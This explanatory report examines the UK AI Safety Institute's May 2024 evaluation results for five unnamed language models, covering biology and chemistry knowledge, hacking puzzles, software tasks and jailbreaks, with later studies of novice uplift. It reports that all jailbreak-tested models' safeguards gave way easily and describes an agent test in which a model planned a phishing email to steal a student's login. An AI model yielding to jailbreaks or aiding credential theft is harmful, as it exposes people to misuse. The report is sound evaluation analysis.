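# The UK AI Safety Institute's May 2024 test results for five unnamed AI models

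## The institute, the five models and what was published on 20 May 2024

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and tests the safeguards meant to prevent their misuse. On 20 May 2024 it published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024), a post with selected results for five large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. All five came from major laboratories and were already in public use. AISI withheld their names and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the initials.

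The tests fell into four groups: questions on chemistry and biology, hacking puzzles, software tasks that the models had to carry out without supervision, and attempts to get past the models' safeguards. Safeguards are the training and other measures meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. AISI put four findings at the head of the post:

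- Several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.
- Several models solved simple hacking puzzles aimed at high-school students but struggled with puzzles aimed at university students.
- Two models completed short software tasks but could not plan and carry out more complex ones.
- All the models tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers without any jailbreak.

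### Origin and role of the institute

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched AISI at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had come into government that June to lead a taskforce on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at the time), and this taskforce became the institute. Hogarth wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had a single AI researcher when he arrived. Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in his report of 5 February, *AI Safety Institute*, and by May there were over 30.

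The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* sets out the institute's mission, which was to spare the country surprises. Ministers therefore made its first job to build the means of testing powerful new models before release. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold.

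This agreement was voluntary. In its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published on 9 February, AISI described itself as a secondary check and "not a regulator", and said it was not responsible for any company's decision to release a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, thought this arrangement too weak and argued for new statutory powers in *Safety first?*, published three days before the May results. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it objected that AISI could examine a model only if the company agreed, and could neither block a release nor attach conditions to one. It also pointed to reporting by Politico that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the promised early access to their latest models. Hogarth, however, wrote of "real engagement"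 from the companies.

The May results don't show which of these two accounts is right, because they came from models that anyone could already use. AISI ran the tests in April 2024. It sent its jailbreaks through the standard interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model, so they needed no privileged access. Hogarth called the tests a baseline exercise. In October 2024, AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it periodically tested public systems to have something to compare new systems with. By that explanation, the April tests gave the institute a reference point for its later work but were a poor basis for judging whether any one product was fit for sale. AISI wrote in the May post that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

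The institute published the results the day before the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*). On 20 May the government also announced a San Francisco office for AISI and a partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Hogarth's progress report listed the test results as the first of three "products" the institute had shipped.

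### In what sense these results were the first

Much of the press coverage, including Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), presented the post as the institute's first published AI testing results. The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* and Computer Weekly both carried a statement from Hogarth, who said it was the first time AISI had been able to share "some details of our model evaluation work" with the public.

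Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the document AISI published on 9 February, which already contained findings in all the areas the May post would cover. With the security company Trail of Bits, the institute had broken a cyber-attack down into stages and discrete tasks and scored language models on each task against experts. It concluded that there might be a limited number of tasks on which a public model would help a novice. The scores relied on security experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working without a model. With Faculty AI, the institute had also tried various ways around a model's safeguards. Basic prompting broke them immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and sometimes the safeguards did not trigger at all.

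AISI's researchers had also run a set of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The February document described a test in which the research organisation METR told an agent (a model set up to take a sequence of actions with software tools) to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an email account to send it from. This material already indicated that models knew a good deal of biology, that their safeguards gave way easily and that they struggled to complete long tasks, so the four May headlines would have held few surprises for anyone who had read it.

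In May, AISI described its methods in more detail than before. It gave several models the same tests, published separate results for each, and described the question sets, the grading and the number of attempts. It had published its February jailbreak finding without a success rate, the number of questions or a comparison between models. The microbiology figure showed a trend over two years, but no scores for individual models or humans. AISI had also warned that its summit demonstrations, including the phishing agent, were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluation research. The progress report's narrower claim that the May publication was AISI's "first technical blog post" on its evaluations is accurate.

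AISI had already tested at least one model before the April exercise. Hogarth noted in the same report that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. Hogarth gave no results and promised to share more "in due course". The first detailed results AISI published were therefore for models already on the market, and it had yet to publish details of the pre-deployment testing it was founded to do.

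Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* made a larger claim, that AISI was the first government-backed organisation in the world to reveal the results of its evaluations. The February findings do not contradict this claim, because they also came from AISI. At most, they make the date of that first three months earlier.

### Which model took which test

The post is usually described as a test of five models, but only the chemistry and biology questions have results for all five. AISI mentioned in passing that for some problems it had concentrated on a subset of the most capable models. It divided the software tasks into short-horizon tasks, which would take a human expert less than an hour, and long-horizon tasks, which could take more than four hours and up to 20. By colour, the reported results are these:

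| Test | Red | Purple | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology questions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hacking puzzles | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Short-horizon software tasks | none | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Long-horizon software tasks | none | yes | contradictory | yes | none |
| Jailbreaks | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |

The hacking row is unclear because the text and the outside readings of the chart do not match. AISI wrote that it gave the puzzles to "each model", which should mean five, and it did not identify any result by colour. *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, a Data Phoenix news item that drew on the charts, reported that three out of four tested models solved the high-school puzzles. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that four models could solve them, which could in principle mean four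 out of five. Most likely, the chart had bars for four models, and AISI either did not test the fifth or left its result out of the post. Neither article named the colours in that test.

The jailbreak results cover only four of the five models, Red, Purple, Blue and Green. AISI's headline that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable is true if "tested" means "tested for jailbreaks", but readers would naturally take it to mean all five, because the post had just said that AISI assessed five models and that jailbreaks were among the things it assessed them for. Computer Weekly introduced five models and then reported that all of them were vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine wrote of four out of the five. The post doesn't show how Yellow's safeguards would have held up.

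AISI contradicted itself within one paragraph about whether it tested Green on long-horizon tasks. It stated that it evaluated Purple, Green and Blue on both short-horizon and long-horizon tasks, then two sentences later that it did not assess Green on long-horizon tasks. A printout from the morning of publication has both sentences, so later editing did not introduce the conflict, and AISI did not correct it when it added a note about its change of name in 2025. The second statement is probably right. Green completed less than 10% of the short-horizon tasks, so testing it on longer ones would have told AISI little, and leaving it out would fit AISI's remark about concentrating on the most capable models. If AISI did leave Green out, the finding that no model could complete a long-horizon task rests on two models.

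In its October 2024 account of lessons learned, AISI gave a different total, referring to its published results of testing "4 large language models from major companies". It may have been thinking of the four models in the jailbreak results or the four that apparently appeared in the hacking chart, or it may have miscounted. The May post identifies five models by colour and reports chemistry and biology scores for each, so this report uses five.

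These gaps limit what one can say about any single model. Red, Purple and Blue performed similarly to human experts on the science questions and were also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which is the combination a government would worry about most. Green was slightly weaker than the experts and was also vulnerable. Yellow has results for only one of these two tests, and Red has none for software tasks. Ranking the five from most to least dangerous would require results that AISI did not publish.

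### How AISI scored the models

AISI measured three aspects of the models' responses. Compliance is whether a model goes along with a harmful request. Correctness is whether its answer to a question is right. Completion is whether it finishes a task, such as a coding challenge. AISI measured correctness on the science questions and completion on the hacking puzzles and software tasks. It measured both compliance and correctness in the jailbreak tests, because a jailbroken model may comply but give a worse answer, and a wrong answer to a dangerous question is presumably less dangerous than a right one.

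A program can check whether a model has solved a hacking puzzle, because the solution is a fixed piece of text. Free-text answers about laboratory technique need judgment, and AISI used a second language model for much of this grading. It compared the grading model's marks with those of human graders on a subset of answers. On partly correct answers, the grading model agreed with the humans less well than the humans agreed with each other. In October AISI explained that, in its tests, domain experts write a marking guide setting out what a fully or partly correct answer must contain, the grading model applies the guide, and the institute calibrates the model using scores from human experts. AISI thought open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do, though multiple-choice questions would be far easier to mark.

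AISI also wrote there that automated tests do not mirror the way people use a model and should not be used alone to support strong claims. They help identify where slower methods are worth using, such as having specialists probe a model by hand or running trials in which some people work with the model and others without it. AISI's scheme had three tiers of testing. The lightest consisted of automated tests that take a few days, and AISI said these gave low accuracy and low confidence that they had found the most a model can do. AISI did not assign the April exercise to a tier, but the question sets and puzzles seem to belong to the lightest. The jailbreaks, which its staff developed for each model, come closer to the second.

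For the puzzles and software tasks, AISI put each model inside a scaffold. A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is software that runs the code the model writes, shows it the output and lets it choose the next step, repeating this until the model finishes or reaches its text limit. AISI's scaffold gave the models a Python interpreter, a command line and the ability to edit files. The same model may score higher with a better scaffold, so a failure in April 2024 shows only that the model failed with the one AISI used. The institute conceded in October that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be drawing out nearly all of a model's abilities.

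AISI ran the tests with Inspect, its own library for writing and running evaluations, which handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, scaffolds and grading by model. The UK government had released Inspect to the public on 10 May 2024, ten days before the results, and its *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presented the release as a step towards a consistent way of testing AI around the world. Outsiders could therefore use the same software as AISI, but they could not repeat the tests. The science questions, ten of the hacking puzzles and one of the two sets of harmful questions were private, and because the models were unnamed, nobody could compare even a score on the public puzzles with AISI's.

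### What repeated attempts do to a score

AISI gave the models several attempts at most tasks, and its scoring method varied by test. It averaged five runs on the science questions and ten runs of each variant on the short-horizon software tasks. A hacking puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts. For jailbreaks, AISI reported one figure for the first answer and another for the most compliant of five answers to the same question under the same attack.

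Averaging makes a score steadier and leaves its expected level where it was. Counting the best of several attempts pushes it up, often by a lot. Suppose a model succeeds on an item with probability *p* at each attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The model fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails *k* times running with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is therefore

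1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, this comes to 1 − 0.03125, or about 97%, so a model that refuses a harmful request half the time will look almost defenceless on this measure.

The formula depends on the attempts being independent. That assumption is reasonable if a model chooses its words with some randomness and begins each attempt afresh. If a model gives nearly the same reply every time, five attempts reveal little more than one. The formula also applies to one question at a time and can mislead if it is used on the average for a whole set. For example, a model that always answers half of the harmful questions and always refuses the other half has a rate of 50% whether it is given one attempt or five. AISI found that under its attacks every model in the jailbreak results complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question, so the models reliably refused hardly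 any of them.

The best of several attempts is a fair measure when the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system usually can, because the attack either works or fails, and trying again takes little effort. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can see whether it has stopped refusing. But a novice with five different answers to a question about laboratory work may not be able to tell which is right, so AISI's choice of an average was sounder for the science questions.

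## Chemistry and biology questions compared with human experts

The chemistry and biology test was the only one of AISI's four that human specialists also took. The institute's February 2024 microbiology results did not include human scores. The May results included a comparison with humans, and AISI used it to claim that several models had "expert-level knowledge" of chemistry and biology.

### The questions and the experts

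Experts wrote the test's 600-odd questions, and because these were private, it is unlikely that any model had met the answers in training. AISI chose subjects that matter for security and sorted the questions into four areas:

| Area | What a person needs in order to answer | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Facts common in textbooks and online | Two experts answered each question |
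| Advanced biology | Particular biology papers, or laboratory experience | Eleven experts each answered some of the questions |
| Advanced chemistry | Particular chemistry papers, or laboratory experience | Three experts answered each question |
| Automating biology | A detailed understanding of lab robots and cloud laboratories | Three experts answered each question |

Cloud laboratories run experiments from instructions that customers send remotely. They presumably interested AISI because someone who can hand over the practical work needs less skill.

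Some questions are like those of a novice looking for information, and others are like those of an expert trying to work faster. The novice questions are hard because they often contain a mistake that the model has to notice. In an invented example, a novice asks which antibiotic will clear a virus from a dish of cells, and a good answer has to start by explaining that antibiotics do not act on viruses. The expert questions are hard because they cover narrow topics or use a lot of jargon.

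AISI refined its questions using the method behind GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions described in its title as "Google-proof". GPQA is multiple-choice, whereas AISI asked for free-text answers. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a later account of AISI's method, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer free text because people ask chatbots open questions in real life, and because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options. They also acknowledge that question writers often lapse into writing exam-like questions.

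The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience in chemistry or biology. They knew the question format, could search the web and spent up to an hour on each question. AISI mentions no tools for the models in this test, so they probably answered without any. If so, the experts had an advantage, which makes the models' scores more impressive.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen treat experts with web access and plenty of time as a possible upper bound on what humans can do. They also describe how such a baseline can come out too low. When AISI paid people a base rate per answer and a bonus for each correct one, some gave up on questions that looked too hard and typed a short wrong answer to move on to the next. They don't say whether this happened in the May comparison. If it did, the models were compared with scores lower than the experts could have achieved.

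### What the models scored

AISI showed the results in a bar chart of correct, partly correct and incorrect answers for each model and for the experts, but gave no percentages in the text. Basic biology was the easiest area. Overall, AISI found that all the models except Yellow and Green performed similarly to the experts.

AISI compared the models with human experts using an ordinal mixed-effects regression. "Ordinal" means that the method treats the three grades as ordered, with partly correct in the middle. "Mixed-effects" means that it allows for variation between items or groups, such as differences in question difficulty. The result includes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

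Yellow gave answers graded as incomplete or partly complete more often than the other models and the experts did (p < 0.001). Green was "marginally weaker" than the experts (p < 0.05), but the evidence for this is thin because AISI tested five models and did not mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If all five models were exactly as good as the experts and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value falling below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real comparisons shared an expert baseline and so were not independent, which makes this figure only a rough guide. The result for Yellow is strong enough to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

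Yellow's result is harder to interpret. A model may give incomplete answers because it knows less, because it writes briefly or because it withholds detail on subjects that sound dangerous. The sample grading instructions that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen later published have a separate grade for refusals, which also covers answers that seem reluctant or steer the user towards something safer. AISI's May chart had only three grades, and the post does not explain how AISI graded refusals. If they counted as incorrect or incomplete, the chart would not distinguish caution from lack of knowledge. There are no jailbreak results for Yellow, so nothing else indicates how readily it refused.

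Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions about coming up with experimental approaches (ideation). AISI attributed this to a combination of very specific knowledge and creativity, noting that Purple had suggested particular versions of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. When asked for code to control laboratory robots, however, models sometimes invented function names, which makes the code fail when it runs.

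AISI published no scores for either observation. When five models' results are split by topic, a model will do unusually well or badly on some topics partly by chance. The invented functions are easier to interpret than the ideation result, because checking whether a function exists doesn't require judging the quality of an experimental idea.

### How far to trust the grading

AISI used a language model to grade the answers. It adjusted this automated grader to agree better with human expert graders, then checked it on answers it had set aside. Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked an answer correct that humans had judged incorrect. This error would do the most to exaggerate what a model knows, so the low rate is reassuring. AISI gave no rate for the opposite error, failing an answer that a human would have accepted.

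To measure the weaker agreement over partly correct answers, AISI used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

AISI reported a kappa of 0.52 between the automated grader and humans, and 0.8 between one human and another. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

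An invented case gives a sense of these numbers. Suppose that two graders each mark half of all answers correct, a quarter partly correct and a quarter incorrect. If they handed out these grades at random, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375 of the answers. With that level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to actual agreement on 70% of answers:

(0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.52

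A kappa of 0.8 corresponds to agreement on 87.5%:

(0.875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

In this example, the automated grader disagrees with a human on 30 of every 100 answers, while two humans disagree with each other on 12 or 13. The true percentages depend on how often AISI's graders used each grade, which the post does not include.

Basic kappa counts every disagreement equally, so grading an answer partly correct when a human marked it correct lowers the score as much as grading it incorrect. If most of the disagreements in May were over the middle grade, as AISI's description suggests, 0.52 may understate how closely the grader matched the humans. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can take account of how far apart two grades are. They report values of 0.75 to 0.90 for AISI's finished question sets. Those values are not directly comparable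 with 0.52, though AISI wrote in May that it had already improved the grader since the tests.

For the comparison with experts, a grader's bias matters more than its random errors. Equal strictness towards everyone doesn't change the ranking, but a grader that favours the way language models write gives the models an unearned advantage. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check for this by comparing how often the grader and human experts mark answers from each source as correct. By this measure, they found no grader that favoured its own output. AISI gave no bias figures for the May test.

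Random errors, by contrast, make it harder to tell a good set of answers from a slightly worse one, which makes a finding of "similar to human experts" more likely. Yellow's result stood out despite this, but it depends heavily on the "partly correct" grade, where the grader was least reliable.

### What "expert-level knowledge" can mean

AISI based its claim on finding no significant difference between most of the models and the experts. This is weaker than finding that they performed equally well, because a test can fail to detect a difference that exists.

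To see how large an undetected gap could be, suppose one of the four areas had 150 questions and a model and the experts each got 45% of them right. If their answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 150), or about 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 11 points in either side's favour, or about 6 points with 600 questions. Giving both sides the same questions, as AISI did at least in part, would make the comparison more precise. To support a claim of equality, AISI could have named in advance the largest gap it would regard as negligible and then shown that the interval lay inside it, but it reported no such test.

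The small number of experts adds uncertainty to the human baselines that more questions would not remove. If the same two people answered all the basic biology questions, the baseline measures only their performance, and adding a third biologist might have moved it by several points. Advanced biology had eleven experts, but each answered only some of the questions. The chart also listed separate question counts for models and humans, so the experts may not have answered everything the models did.

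A model can match human experts on tests like these and still get more than half of the answers wrong, because the experts' own scores are low. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives average scores for PhD holders or equivalent professionals of 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, on sets of more than 280 open questions each. These may not be the questions AISI used in May 2024, but AISI wrote those too, on similar subjects and by similar methods. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

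The result is still meaningful because the questions were hard by design, and a person with a PhD who missed most of them in an hour would still know far more than the public. But people usually consult an expert because they expect a correct answer, and matching an expert's score on very hard questions doesn't assure them that a model's answer will be correct.

AISI described the tests in its May post as "focused on knowledge retrieval", but the post's headline did not include this qualification. AISI planned to move on to tests of longer scientific planning and execution, and to trials measuring how much better people perform with a model. Its later *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* called knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

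Question tests are more useful for ruling danger out than for proving it. An essay by a METR researcher (METR, 2026) explains that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores as evidence that the models posed little biological risk. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help much with the work. Once models match the experts, the test no longer provides this reassurance, but it doesn't show that the danger is real either. By this reasoning, the May results mattered because they weakened an easy argument for safety.

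### Later tests of knowledge and planning

Later evidence supports what AISI claimed in May 2024 about models' ability to answer questions, and goes well beyond it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that a model first beat biology PhDs on its open biology questions at the beginning of 2024, so the April tests took place around the time the best models were starting to match the experts. By 2025 the leading models were up to 60% above the expert baseline. If that percentage is relative to the experts' 38%, the best model scored about 61%. Performance in chemistry was catching up.

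AISI also asked models about experiments that had gone wrong. A model first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2024, and the best model later scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. AISI also had models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and graded them on a ten-point scale. A score below five meant that the protocol lacked an essential part. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check the grading.

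AISI also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the group with a model would have.

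Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect on computer-based work as well. Novices did eight sets of biology tasks, either with several leading models or with the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with models did better than the experts on three.

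The study was small, with 10 participants from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, so the comparison may favor the novices. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

Models have also improved at the robot work they failed at in AISI's test. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that made a liquid-handling robot successfully assemble DNA. The model had software tools and could carry out several steps, whereas AISI's models had apparently just written an answer. Part of the progress since 2024 may come from the tools, because a model that can run its own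 code can get an error when a function doesn't exist and try again.

Designing experiments remains harder. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests how well models decide which experiments to run in simulations of real laboratories, built mostly from those laboratories' own data. The strongest model averaged below 50 out of 100. The most common experimental mistake by Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of autumn 2026, was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. The score doesn't compare models with human scientists, but the mistake is a basic one. Purple did well at ideation, but proposing a good experiment in answer to a question is only the start of an investigation.

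Interpreting experimental results is another part of the job that AISI's questions could barely test. In November 2026, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data. The company observes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on charts chosen for scientific papers may miss.

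### Novices in a real laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model can help an untrained person do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off.

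The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker gene. Participants received the goals but no protocols or training on the equipment.

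Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). Most experts and forecasters in a survey that accompanied the trial had expected the models to help much more. They predicted that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the internet-only group would succeed.

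The trial's failure to find a clear benefit calls for as much caution as AISI's "similar to experts" result. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

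Results on individual tasks and steps give some reason to think the models helped a little. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22. After seeing the data, they also made a pooled estimate that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

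One explanation for the gap between this trial and the question tests is that people learn much laboratory skill by doing and watching, and find it hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Another explanation is that novices do not know how to get good help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most test questions, in precise technical language, and that an expert can recognise a bad answer. A novice may not know what to ask next. AISI partly anticipated this by writing some questions as a novice would ask them, but it tested single answers, and a novice in a laboratory has to keep the conversation going for weeks.

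The models' advice was also often wrong, most clearly in the DNA assembly task, where they frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and concluded from these errors that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Of the possible explanations, this one casts the most doubt on the phrase "expert-level knowledge". The trial's models were newer than AISI's five and had been chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, yet they often failed on questions that came up in actual work.

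This is also the explanation that better models would weaken most. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, a 2026 model recommends the right DNA fragments and assembly method, where an earlier model had recommended the wrong ones. Even with better advice, a novice would still have to do the work by hand.

AISI's own laboratory studies appear more positive than the trial. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rate for a group without a model, so the first statement does not show that the model helped. The second is a correlation, which could arise because more motivated people both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found that heavier use did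 not predict success in cell culture.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical tasks. The results of Zhang and of Hong fit this view, but the two groups measured different skills, and the laboratory trial was too imprecise to show how much the benefits differ.

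Developers now have the same difficulty interpreting tests of new models before release. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that one outlier strongly influenced them, but it still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which a small, inconclusive trial cannot establish.

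Larger trials take time. METR's researcher, who worked on the Hong trial, says it cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay proposes repeating such trials about every six months and using the results to check how useful the faster question tests are. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but is still at an early stage.

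## Hacking puzzles written for school and university students

AISI used capture-the-flag challenges to test whether public models could perform the basic operations of a cyber-attack. The challenges are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program could mark the answers, so these tests did not have the grading difficulties of the science questions.

### How the puzzles work

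A puzzle's designer builds a weakness into a file, a program or a small server and hides the flag behind it. In an invented example, a website shows the flag only to its administrator, whom it recognises by a cookie, a short text stored in the visitor's browser. The solver finds "admin=no" in the cookie, changes it to "admin=yes" and reloads the page, which then displays the flag. Other puzzles take more work, such as writing a script to generate a QR code.

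The marking program only compares the submitted text with the flag, so a model that finds the weakness but mistypes one command gets the same zero as a model that never understood the puzzle. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports many such near misses. Anthropic's model Claude solved 6 of 21 puzzles when a person ran the code it wrote. For more than six others, it described the right steps but its code or its answer was wrong.

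Of the 105 puzzles AISI used, 83 came from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's public set for high-school students, and 12 came from CSAW, New York University's public competition for university students. AISI's experts wrote the other 10 and kept them private. AISI did not say how hard those 10 were.

For harder puzzles, AISI followed Shao and colleagues in adding specialist software to its scaffold. Their toolkit included Ghidra, which turns a compiled program back into something close to readable code, and commands for checking a flag and for giving up. The command for giving up was there because stuck models kept repeating, in different words, that they were stuck. AISI counted a puzzle as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

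### What the models solved

AISI showed each model's percentages in a bar chart but gave no exact figures in the text. The most capable models solved more than half of the 83 high-school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file (work out what a program does without its original code), but made no progress on any other type. Cryptography was the hardest type overall.

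Shao and colleagues published more detail on a similar test. They gave models 26 puzzles from the 2023 CSAW qualifying round, with ten attempts at each and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 12, its older GPT-3.5 solved 6, and Mixtral, an open model, solved 5. The table shows how often GPT-4's attempts succeeded:

| Type of puzzle | What the solver has to do | GPT-4's successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
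| Reverse engineering | Work out how a program behaves and extract the flag | 53.3% |
| Miscellaneous | Analyse data, traffic or other material | 40.0% |
| Binary exploitation | Make a running program misbehave, for example by overfilling its memory | 36.6% |
| Web | Exploit a flaw in a website | 16.0% |
| Cryptography | Break a weak encryption scheme | 0.0% |

The results agree with AISI's at both ends of the table, but GPT-4 also had some success with websites and binary exploitation. The number of attempts could explain part of the difference. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but a 27% chance in three. This can hardly explain the difference in binary exploitation, where more than a third of GPT-4's attempts succeeded. More likely, AISI's 12 puzzles were harder or included very few of each type.

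AISI said the models "struggled" with university-level problems, but this test had no human scores for comparison, unlike the chemistry and biology test. A competition aimed at students may contain many puzzles that most students cannot solve. Shao and colleagues found from the scoreboard of the 2023 qualifying round that the 1,176 teams solved an average of six of the same 26 puzzles. GPT-4's points would have put it 135th, in the top 12%. Some of those teams may have made little effort, which would make the average easier to match. Even so, a model could fail most of AISI's university puzzles and still do as well as a typical team.

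Refusals may also have lowered the scores. In a separate contest that Shao and colleagues studied, ChatGPT sometimes declined to help with hacking until the contestants explained that they were students or that the puzzle was an exercise. A refusal produces no flag, so an automatic marker records it as a failure. AISI did not report how often the models refused these puzzles, or whether it tried to prevent refusals.

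The finding that models could do beginner-level work is easier to corroborate. Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to Bandit, an online game for beginners. Of the 25 levels that worked with their set-up, the model solved 18 unaided and two more after small hints. It did best on levels that needed only a single step, such as finding a file or decoding some text.

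### Could the models have seen the solutions?

Players often post solutions to public puzzles online, so a language model's training data may include them. AISI wrote its ten private puzzles to check for this. If the models had relied on memorized solutions, they should have done worse on the private puzzles. They performed "comparably" on both sets, so AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results.

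The reasoning is sound if the private puzzles were as hard as the public ones. If the private puzzles were easier, a model could reach the same score on them without remembered solutions. AISI also did not specify which public set it used for the comparison. The models' scores on the high-school and university sets were far apart, so a score on the private puzzles could hardly have been comparable to both.

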